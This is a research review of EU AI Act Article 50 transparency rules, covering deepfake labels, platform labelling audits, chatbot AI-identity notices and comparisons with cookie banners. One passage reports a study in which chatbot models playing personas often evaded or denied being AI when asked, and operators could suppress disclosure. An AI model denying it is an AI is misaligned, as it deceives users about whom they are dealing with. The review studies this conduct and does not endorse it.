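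Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. Information that people know to be false can still shape their judgement, particularly if nothing replaces it. But the effect may have been larger here because the official was a fictional character. Some participants may have treated the video as part of the story, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character is guilty without thinking that the actor is. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

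Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) have since found similar results in two larger experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In each, 1,250 UK adults read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. This time the warning was stronger, adding that the content was probably false. It reduced how guilty people thought the politician was, but they were still more suspicious than participants who had seen no video.

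In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. This case was also fictional, so it doesn't settle the objection about stories. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study of politicians with similar results. Support for the targeted candidates fell even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

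All these warnings were more forceful than an ordinary AI label. Participants in Spearing and colleagues' experiments saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video began, and the researchers expect a subtler label to have less effect. Viewers who see "AI-generated" in the corner of a video also have to infer that the event may never have happened.

### People who disclose AI use lose trust

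AI labels can also affect how much people trust whoever used the AI. The design agency Ergomania summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which Americans judged the same piece of work with or without a note that AI had helped to make it. They trusted the author less when they saw the note. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to people expecting human expertise behind a piece of work and learning from the note that they were wrong. Softer wording, such as adding that a human had reviewed the result, did not restore trust.

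This *trust penalty* seems to conflict with the chatbot experiment, where an AI-identity notice did not make people feel colder towards the chatbot or think worse of the campaign. People's prior assumptions probably explain the difference. Almost everyone in the chatbot experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, so the notice did not disappoint anyone. Readers of a report or an application normally assume that a person wrote it. If this is right, a notice reduces trust in a company most when people learn something new from it.

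Art shows a similar pattern. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who see unlabelled pictures tend to think humans made the ones they like, and earlier research found that people rate a work lower when they later learn that AI made it. But liking a picture could be either a cause or an effect of thinking that a human made it.

The penalty also depends on context. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The EU's rules will produce such mixtures because they require labels on only some content.

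According to Ergomania, Schilke and Reimann also found that people who use AI lose even more trust when someone else exposes it than when they disclose it themselves. Anyone likely to be caught is therefore better off disclosing. A company that thinks it won't be caught has a reason to stay silent, much as an ad-funded website has a reason to hide the "reject" button. An intent disclosure would give a campaign even more reason to stay silent, because it reduces the campaign's influence and damages its reputation.

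### Most studies measure opinions instead of behaviour

The studies rarely measure the same outcomes, which is one reason people can cite them for opposite conclusions. The table covers only notices that AI is involved or that a video is fake, not intent disclosures.

| Study | Recognition that AI was involved | Belief in the content | Opinion or trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, chatbot | Already 98% without a notice | Not measured | No meaningful change | Hardly anyone left |
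| Gallegos and colleagues, text | Rose from 31% to 95% | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change in willingness to share |
| Wang and colleagues, news article | Not measured | Slightly lower | No significant change in support for the policy | Less interest in learning more |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, deepfakes | Higher after a specific warning | Lower, but well above zero | Not a main outcome | Not measured |
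| Schilke and Reimann, disclosed AI use | Not the outcome tested | Not the outcome tested | Lower trust in the author | Not the outcome tested |

The evidence in the last column is the weakest, because most entries report what people said they would do, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. The chatbot entry describes real behaviour, but it isn't very informative. Of the 1,025 people who reached either version of the notice, 15 quit before the chat began. The participants had signed up through a platform that pays people to complete studies, so they had a reason to stay that real customers would not have.

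In experiments with AI-generated videos, both *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* and *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made the videos seem less authentic but had no detectable direct effect on people's trust or their intention to share the videos. A regulator could call this a success if the goal was for people to know where videos come from, but not if it was to slow the spread of fakes.

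Labels may reduce a social media post's engagement (its likes, comments and shares). Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, cite two studies from 2026 that found lower engagement with labelled posts, and warn that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. But the comparison of ten label designs found no effect on engagement. Lower engagement would be useful if it slowed the spread of misleading videos, but it would also reduce the audience of an honest illustrator who labels every picture, without affecting people who ignore the rules.

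### Labels affect true claims and unlabelled content too

Many experiments test labels only on misleading material, where any loss of belief looks like an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed theirs to detect harms as well. In April 2025, they showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made picture, and the four combinations were equally common. One true claim with an AI-made picture was about Lady Gaga's appearance in a television series, and one false claim was that migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.

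One group of participants saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made picture, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Participants decided whether each claim was true. If labels made people think harder, the participants who saw them should have judged claims more accurately. If people took a label as a sign of falsehood, they should have rejected more of the labelled claims and accepted more of the unlabelled ones, whether or not the claims were true.

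The results fit the second possibility better. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-made pictures, as legislators hope. But they also made participants less willing to believe true claims with labelled pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. People used the label, which describes how a picture was made, to judge whether the claim was true.

This shortcut may work better in real life than it did in the experiment, where half of the claims with AI-made pictures were true, so rejecting all of them would have been right only half the time. If nine in ten news claims with AI-made pictures were false, rejecting all of them would be right 90% of the time. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI-made pictures on fact-checking websites and had to write some themselves, but those websites are not a fair sample of social media because fact-checkers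 look for falsehoods. The shortcut will become less reliable as more honest publishers use AI for illustrations, and it offers no protection against the common trick of putting a false caption on a genuine photograph.

Greater trust in unlabelled content resembles the *implied truth effect*, which researchers first found with fact-checking labels. When a platform marks some posts as false, people tend to assume it has checked the others. Mitrevska and colleagues note that this happened even after researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked.

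Warnings can also make people doubt real content. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning about deepfakes did not persuade people that the video they saw was fake, but it made them less sure of the official's guilt, even when the confession was real. A specific, false warning on the real video made many people think it was a deepfake. Someone caught on camera could benefit from such doubt by claiming the recording is fake, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*. In the third experiment, however, the false warning had no clear effect on whether people thought the real video was fake. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a label on one article did not make people more worried about misinformation in general.

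Which of the two reactions people have may depend on whether they think someone has sorted the real from the fake. A general warning doesn't identify which videos are fake, so it casts doubt on all of them. Labels on particular posts suggest that someone has checked the rest. Höltervennhoff and colleagues reinforced this impression by telling participants that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated.

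The most worrying case for the EU's rules is a deepfake that should have a label but doesn't. The finding about false claims with human-made pictures suggests that people would believe such a deepfake more readily once other AI content carries labels, but this evidence is indirect because those pictures were genuine. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels increased belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content, but they don't report the size of the effect. They also found that platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes in their own sample. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people, who often considered a missing label on an AI-made image worse than a false label on a human-made one. Some expected to lose trust in the labels after only a few mistakes.

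## Are AI transparency notices appearing where they should?

The absence of an AI label may make a deepfake more convincing. The best measurements so far of how often AI content is labeled come from social media, where researchers can collect thousands of posts and check them for labels.

In late August 2026, a few weeks after Article 50 began to apply, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using new accounts and 20 search terms. Fifteen terms concerned subjects on which a fake could do public harm, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 of them from the risk-related searches. The team also uploaded its own AI-made files to see which the platforms would label.

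### Which posts are deepfakes?

Auditors of AI labels must first decide which posts need a label, whereas auditors of cookie banners can simply look for a "reject" button. Rijsbosch and colleagues based their test on the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines. They first asked whether the image or video had been generated, or altered beyond standard edits such as cropping and colour correction. If so, they checked it against the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which requires that it resemble something that exists and falsely appear real. Following the guidelines, they took "something that exists" to include anything that could plausibly exist, which covers an invented flood but not a dragon. They judged resemblance by whether the post looked like a genuine recording.

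They applied the definition from the viewpoint of someone with limited digital skills who watches the post once at normal speed, which makes it easier for a post to qualify. They also counted fakes made without AI, such as realistic game footage, though 72 of the 75 deepfakes they found probably came from generative AI. At this stage they ignored any watermark or caption disclosing AI use, so that they could judge separately whether a post needed a label and whether it had one.

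Two people examined most of the posts independently. They initially agreed 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed most often about whether a post closely resembled something real (78% agreement) and whether the thing it showed could exist (81%). The researchers settled every disagreement by discussion. Some were mistakes, but others arose because the guidelines are hard to apply to the variety of material on social media, such as a compilation that hides a fake clip among real ones. A platform that read the guidelines more strictly would identify fewer deepfakes and might have a different labelling rate.

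The researchers probably also missed the most convincing fakes, because they required clear visual signs before classifying anything as AI-generated. Five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the annotators found no clear evidence of AI in them. Either the platform had information the annotators lacked, or it labelled genuine footage.

### A third of the deepfakes had a label

Of the 43 deepfakes found in the risk-related searches, 14 (33%) had an AI label, added by either the platform or the person posting. Because the sample is small, the true share among similar posts could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. Rates on individual platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, but there were too few posts to rank the platforms.

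Among the deepfakes from both kinds of search that had a view count, the median was 160,000 views and the average was 8 million, so a few must have had far more views than the rest.

Coverage was better for AI content in general. About 58% of the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in the sample had either a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture. Some of those disclosures were easy to miss, since 14 of the 31 posts with a disclosure in the picture had only the small Gemini symbol that Google's AI tool puts in the corner. Posts from the AI-related searches had labels more often than the others, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption also tend to use the platform's labelling tool.

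The other 29 deepfakes can't all be counted as violations, because the AI Act's duty to label doesn't cover platforms, private individuals or deepfakes made before August 2026. The sample included posts from as early as August 2023.

Platforms have a looser responsibility under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The largest ones must assess and reduce risks, such as those to elections and public security. The DSA lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure they could take, but doesn't require it. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore don't call their audit a test of legal compliance. They point out that the DSA's obligations are still open to interpretation, and that outsiders can't see everything a platform does, including its detection systems, its discussions with regulators and the posts it removes.

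Removals could greatly affect what auditors find. Platforms must report each moderation decision to a public EU database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined about 153 million reports filed under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Roughly 130 million recorded removals, and only 1.42 million recorded labels. These figures don't show how much synthetic media is labeled, because they count reports instead of posts and a platform may label content without filing a report. But if platforms remove many of the worst deepfakes, auditors will never see them, whether or not they were labeled.

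For an earlier study, Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), researchers collected posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025, before Article 50 applied. The posts were about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Fact-checkers then examined a random sample that gave more weight to posts with more views. Science Feedback's summary, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, describes AI-made misinformation as "largely unlabelled". The topics overlap with the search terms in the August audit, so neither study shows how well platforms label AI content on other subjects.

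### Platforms miss marks they could read

Checking a file for a machine-readable mark should be routine, even though deepfakes are hard to recognise by eye. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They found marks in 15 of the files with free tools. They then posted the files on the four platforms, although they could upload only the videos to YouTube, and checked for labels a day later.

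| Platform | Must people label realistic AI content they post? | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes, but not images | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Yes | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Yes | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The last column comes from the full set of 10,722 posts. On Instagram, 40% of AI labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open, so someone scrolling through videos would rarely see them.

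Whether a platform missed AI content depended on which tool had made it. All four platforms labelled everything made with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's files contained several kinds of mark, and Instagram and X labelled them, but TikTok and YouTube did not. X missed the files from Meta, Adobe and the video app CapCut. The test used one account and one simple scene, so it can't show how often platforms miss AI content in general. But the researchers did not try to hide anything, so some failures occur even when users aren't being deceptive.

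The platforms also removed most of the marks by the time the researchers downloaded their posts again, though those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can detect survived. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to files it had labelled. A person who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore unknowingly remove the evidence of its origin.

YouTube has tried to depend less on marks. In May 2026, it introduced an internal system for detecting AI content, and labels were much more common on videos uploaded from July onwards. Creators can remove a label the system applies, but not one based on more reliable evidence such as embedded metadata. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026), a label doesn't reduce a video's recommendations or advertising income. That removes one reason for creators to avoid disclosure,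 though viewers may still lose interest in labelled videos.

Smaller platforms may do less. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, read the policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 18 described a system for disclosing or labelling AI content. Only nine defined AI-generated content or a related term, and their definitions differed. TikTok's included anything that AI had modified, while the art site Pixiv's required AI to have done all or most of the work, so the same picture could need a label on one site but not the other.

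### Has labelling improved?

Earlier audits found worse results, though they used different methods.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the campaign group AI Forensics, looked at top search results for popular hashtags in June 2025. The online publication Indicator instead uploaded its own AI-made files in October 2025, and repeated the exercise in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

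| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content in search results | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI-made files, posted on five platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
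| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes from risk-related searches | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |

The upload tests are easier to compare, and they suggest real progress. Instagram changed the most. In March, it labelled 15 of the 105 images that Indicator had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, it labelled all five of Rijsbosch and colleagues' files from the same companies. Five files is a small sample, but if Instagram had still been labelling only one in seven, it would have been extremely unlikely to label all five. Indicator found that the device used for uploading could also affect the result, so the two tests aren't perfectly matched.

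Progress hasn't been uniform. *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary of the March audit by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Six months later, YouTube didn't label the one OpenAI video in the September test. Something may have changed at YouTube or OpenAI, or the two audits may have used different OpenAI products.

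It is harder to judge whether ordinary users' posts are better labelled than before. The 2025 figures for TikTok and Instagram cover all AI content, including obvious cartoons, and count an AI hashtag in the caption as a label. The 33% from August 2026 covers only realistic deepfakes on sensitive subjects and doesn't count hashtags. Because the measures differ, the change from half to a third doesn't show whether labelling improved, declined or stayed the same.

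Evidence of a change in who adds the labels is clearer. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 largely automated TikTok accounts for a month in 2025. The accounts had published over 43,000 posts, which received 4.5 billion views. About 55% of their AI content had no label, TikTok had labelled less than 1.4%, and the people running the accounts had labelled the rest. By August 2026, creators had added only 37% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram. Who adds the labels matters because people who intend to deceive viewers won't label their own posts.

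Political AI content often went unlabelled before the EU's duties began. The Quint, an Indian news site, identified about 19 AI-generated videos connected with state elections between January and April 2026, and neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any. Its journalists were searching for suspicious videos, so this isn't a typical sample. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* was more systematic and checked the official accounts of French parties before the 2026 municipal elections. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that most of the AI content in this and similar election audits had no label. A political party is not a private individual, so it can't rely on the AI Act's exemption for personal use if it publishes a deepfake now.

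### Do chatbots admit to being AI when someone asks?

Researchers know much less about where AI-identity notices appear than about where cookie banners do. A chatbot may sit behind a login, in a messaging app or on a telephone line, where a program can't check for a notice as easily as it can scan a website for a cookie banner. One alternative is to test whether the model behind the chatbot reliably discloses that it is an AI when someone asks. If it does, people have some protection even where a company has left out the notice.

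Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Disclosure by Design* for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and also tested two of the models by voice. They asked each version ten times under each of 35 sets of background instructions, making 7,000 trials per text model. The voice tests repeated these in six voices, for 42,000 trials. Another AI model sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 99% of a sample of 200. Evasive answers and claims to be human both counted as failures.

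| Background instructions | How often the text models said they were AI |
|---|---|
| Act as a helpful assistant | Almost always, except Hume's EVI, which did so much less often |
| Play a person with a given name, age and sex | Under half the time for most models |
| Play that person and stay in character | Less often still |

The other five text models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3 Next. A longer description of the character tended to reduce disclosure further, even when it didn't mention identity. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in voice conversations than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

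The fall under role-play is the most worrying result for ordinary businesses. A company that calls its support chatbot Jane and gives it a friendly personality could unintentionally make the model less likely to answer honestly. Someone who wants to deceive can go further. Gausen and colleagues found that operators could suppress disclosure almost completely in all the text models, and that adding an instruction to disclose did not reliably prevent this.

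Each test was limited to a single question in English, whereas a real customer might ask again after an evasive reply. The models tested are also about a year old or more, and developers may have trained newer ones to answer more honestly. In Europe, Article 50(1) requires a notice whether or not people ask. Even a perfect score wouldn't replace that notice, because people who never suspect they are talking to a machine won't ask.

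Even notices that appear on screen can be easy to miss. Gausen and colleagues show examples from January 2026 in which the companion service Character.AI and Anthropic's assistant Claude identified themselves as AI in small type. They suggest the small type may be deliberate, because it satisfies the rules without breaking the immersion some users want. An auditor would record these notices as present, though some users will never see them.

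### What companies do to comply

A company with an ordinary chatbot may find it easy to comply. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes working out what the AI Act would require of them. They rated the AI-identity notice as useful and requiring little effort.

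Someone at the company then checked its chatbot. The feature's name alluded to a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon appeared beside it, and an opening message warned that AI can make mistakes and that users should verify the results. The company concluded that this was enough, documented the decision, and left the product unchanged. This took about two hours, compared with 32 hours to install a system for logging what the AI did.

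This is one small firm, and Jarvers, who studied it, was also the employee responsible for its AI governance. The check took place before the duty applied and before the European Commission had published its guidelines. The opening message probably makes clear that the user is dealing with an AI, but nobody at the company seems to have tested whether users noticed it. Still, the case suggests that cost is a poor excuse for leaving a notice off a simple chatbot.

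Written records of compliance are rare elsewhere. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications. Each project can have a "card", a page that describes it. In September 2026, only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards (0.03%) referred to the AI Act in a relevant way.

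About 81% of those 1,394 cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. These statements were most common on cards for models, appearing on 955 of 1,012. Some owners declared that their model complied and others passed the responsibility to users, but few explained how anyone had complied. Nine cards argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One relied on a computing power threshold that appears in non-binding guidelines, not in the Act's definition.

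The 0.03% figure doesn't measure how many projects carry an AI transparency notice, because a developer can tell users that they are talking to an AI without mentioning the Act, and many projects on the site have no users to inform. The applications matter most because people interact with them directly. Of roughly 1.45 million application cards, 57 had a statement about compliance or responsibility. An inspector would have to open the other applications to find out whether they displayed a notice.

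User complaints wouldn't help much either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on the site in which someone alleged a violation of the Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three of those. Four of the remaining five concerned licences and copyright, not missing notices.

### New York City's earlier experience

New York City has required a notice about AI for longer than the EU has. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software.

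For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and transparency notices, much as a job applicant would. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other 97% didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no notice may use no such software, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

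The city's consumer and worker protection department could have asked employers directly, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work in December 2025 and found that it had received only two complaints in the first two years. Without a notice, applicants had little chance of knowing they had something to complain about. Calling the city's helpline might not have helped, because it misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department checked 32 companies itself and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

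Article 50 creates similar uncertainty. A chatbot without a notice may be unlawful, or its provider may have decided that it is obviously an AI. An unlabelled AI-written article may have had a proper human review that readers can't see. In these cases, outside researchers can count the notices that exist, but can't tell how many are unlawfully missing.

### Enforcement of Article 50 so far

None of the studies published since August 2026 reports a fine or formal decision under Article 50. National authorities may have opened cases without announcing them, and four months is little time to finish one. France fined Google and Facebook over their cookie banners more than three and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. The grace period for adding machine-readable marking to older systems ended only three days ago.

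Authorities will probably find missing marks easier to prove than missing labels. They can generate an image with a company's tool and test the file for a mark, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. To act on an unlabelled deepfake, they must find out who made it, when, and whether that person was acting professionally. The post may not show any of this.

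## Which lessons from cookie banners carry over to AI?

Some failures of cookie banners could happen to any compulsory notice, while others stem from how websites earn money. Legal scholars debated compulsory notices in general long before the AI Act, and their theories help separate these two kinds of failure.

### The case that compulsory notices usually fail

*Mandated disclosure* is a rule that requires one party to give another a standard set of information to help with a decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred such rules in the statutes of three American states. They reviewed research on whether disclosure works, using loans, medical consent and contract terms as their main examples, and concluded that it "chronically fails".

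One explanation for why mandated notices fail is that many things must go right for them to work. Lawmakers must choose a problem that information can solve and specify the right information. Businesses must interpret the rule, gather the facts and present them clearly. Recipients must read the notice, understand it and use it in a decision that many would rather not make.

Each new notice also leaves people less time to read the others, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the *accumulation problem*. Lawmakers consider each notice separately, but the same person receives all of them. No lawmaker would reject a new notice about loans on the grounds that people already get too many about food. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of Chris, an imaginary consumer who reads every disclosure he sees. By the end of breakfast he has read the warnings on his medicine, his vitamins and his toaster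 cord, and has no time left for his newspaper.

Businesses that dislike a rule can obey its letter and defeat its purpose. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make treatment worse. Disclosure rules can also penalise honest organisations. American colleges must publish their crime statistics, so a college that encourages students to report crimes looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. A publisher that labels every AI-made picture could similarly look worse than one that labels only some.

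Ben-Shahar and Schneider write in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's theory fits cookie banners well, because a banner asks people to study a complicated subject before a decision that few of them care about. It fits "You are chatting with an AI system" less well, because nobody needs help to understand that sentence and the company has no data to collect before displaying it. The accumulation of notices and grudging compliance remain problems, though. They also observe that a precise warning is easiest to write once people already know the facts, as happened with cigarettes. The notice on a text chatbot is easy to write because people already know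 what it says, which is also why it adds so little.

Some defenders of disclosure argue that notices can protect people who never read them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026) describes interviews with professionals at American mutual funds. The duty to write accurate disclosures and keep them current brought in lawyers and affected how the funds designed and managed their products. The interviewees have some reason to think their own work useful, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on the notice describing what the business does, because a fund that publishes its investment strategy then has a stated standard to meet. The words "this is an AI" stay the same however badly the chatbot behaves, so writing them gives a company little reason to examine the chatbot.

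### When a notice changes what businesses do

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared 18 disclosure policies, 15 of them American, and found that some worked and others were costly failures. They describe success as a cycle in which a business publishes information, people change their choices because of it, and the business notices and improves what it does. A policy that changes people's choices has an effect, but they call it effective only if the business's response serves the purpose of the law.

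People use the information in a notice only if it is valuable to them, fits into the way they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. The safety sheets that American employers must provide about hazardous chemicals do badly on all three. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the content, and even a worker who understands a sheet perfectly may be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use another chemical.

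The best-known success was in Los Angeles, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1998. Diners see the grade while they are deciding where to eat, and they already understand letter grades from school. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) credited the grades with cleaner restaurants and fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning. An influential earlier study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie put the fall in admissions at 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades.

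That fall now looks doubtful. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness was already falling. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the fall relative to California as a whole, but conceded that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of the south. The comparison with the south matters most because the outbreak hit there. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings that the grades made restaurants cleaner and changed where people ate, so those may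 still hold.

Chile offers better evidence. Since 2016, packaged foods there have had to carry a black-and-white warning for each limit they exceed on sugar, calories, saturated fat or sodium. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, analysed purchases at Walmart, which accounts for over 40% of Chile's supermarket sales. Sugar per dollar spent fell 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell 6%, from 488 to 457. Shoppers chose healthier products, and manufacturers changed their recipes.

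This is a comparison of one retailer's customers before and after the law, which also banned the sale of these foods in schools and their advertising to young children. The warnings may therefore not deserve all the credit. But the differences between products suggest that they had an effect:

| Product | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereals | Sales of products with warnings fell 26% relative to those without | People had misjudged which cereals were unhealthy |
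| Soft drinks | The same comparison showed a fall of only 10% | People already knew which drinks were sugary |
| Yogurt | Manufacturers changed almost every product that exceeded a limit | Cheap sweeteners can replace the sugar |
| Cookies | Manufacturers changed only 5% of such products | Sugar gives cookies their bulk, so they may crumble without it |

A survey in Argentina of what people knew supports the idea that a notice must tell people something new to have an effect. The AI-identity notice in the British chatbot experiment had no effect, most likely because it told people nothing new.

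Chilean shoppers could also act on the warning by taking a different cereal from the same shelf, but a customer using an airline's chatbot usually can't choose a different assistant. Barahona and colleagues found that 59% of spending was on kinds of food in which virtually all products had a warning or none did, so the warning couldn't help anyone choose between products of the same kind. A notice on every chatbot likewise can't help people choose between chatbots.

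Chile's sugar labels and AI labels differ most in what a business can do to avoid them. A yogurt manufacturer must reduce the sugar, which is what the Chilean government wanted, but a publisher can avoid an AI label by hiring a human to make an equally misleading picture. The exception for text in Article 50 of the AI Act comes closest to Chile's approach, because a publisher can avoid that label by having someone properly review the article and take responsibility for it.

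Fung, Graham and Weil add that disclosure suits a problem only if society can accept uneven results. The United States banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it because Congress would not accept that children in some places would breathe more lead than children elsewhere. Fraudulent deepfakes pose a similar problem because a label protects only the people who notice it, and fraudsters don't want to improve their conduct.

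### Three gaps in AI transparency law

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this older research to laws that require developers to describe their training data. Those disclosures are longer and more technical than an AI label, but the three problems the paper identifies can also affect Article 50.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. A California law requires developers to disclose whether their training data include personal information. People who want to know whether a developer used *their* information would need a way to search the data, which no law requires. Article 50 also has this kind of gap. It is meant to protect people from deception, but its notices only disclose the use of AI. A chatbot can still mislead a customer after disclosing that it is a chatbot, and a story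 with an AI-made illustration can be true.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a rule requires and how much effort goes into checking compliance. Nutrition labels on American food, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, show this gap. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped such random checks. Article 50 starts from a stronger position because it has named authorities and large fines behind it, but those authorities have many more posts to check than there are foods in a supermarket.

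The *impact gap* occurs when businesses comply without behaving any better. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a manufacturer is less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. The same could happen with AI labels, since a company risks a fine for omitting a required label, but Article 50 sets no penalty for adding an unnecessary one. Cautious lawyers may therefore recommend labelling everything made with any help from AI. This would produce the mass of meaningless labels that critics fear, even though the law doesn't require them.

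### Comparing the notices feature by feature

| Feature | Cookie banner | AI-identity notice | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks of people | A decision about tracking | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the business gains | Advertising income when people accept | Little, except avoiding a fine | Little, except avoiding a fine; it may lose trust or engagement |
| How often people see it | On many websites, until the site remembers an answer | At least once per session | On each deepfake, and on AI-written public-interest text that nobody has reviewed |
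| How new the information is | Many people expect tracking but don't know the details | Low for text chatbots, higher for realistic voices | Often high, especially for text |
| Who supplies the display | Usually a consent management platform (CMP) | Usually the chatbot's provider | Often a social media platform, though the duty falls on the deployer |
| How easily outsiders can detect a breach | Easily if a button is missing, less easily if the button doesn't work | Fairly easily if they can open the chatbot, unless it counts as obviously an AI | With difficulty, because they must show that AI made the content and that the publisher had a duty to label it |

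AI notices don't require a decision, so much of the research on banner design doesn't apply to them. Moving a "reject" button to a second page can cut refusals by half or more, but an AI notice has no such button. A more general lesson does carry over: small choices that a law leaves to businesses, such as where a message appears, can matter more than the message's wording.

Suppliers matter for AI notices too. Many businesses rent their chatbot from a software company, just as most websites get their banner from a CMP, so a supplier that turns the notice on by default could help thousands of customers comply. AI labels are a harder case because platforms control where labels appear but usually have no duty under Article 50 to add them.

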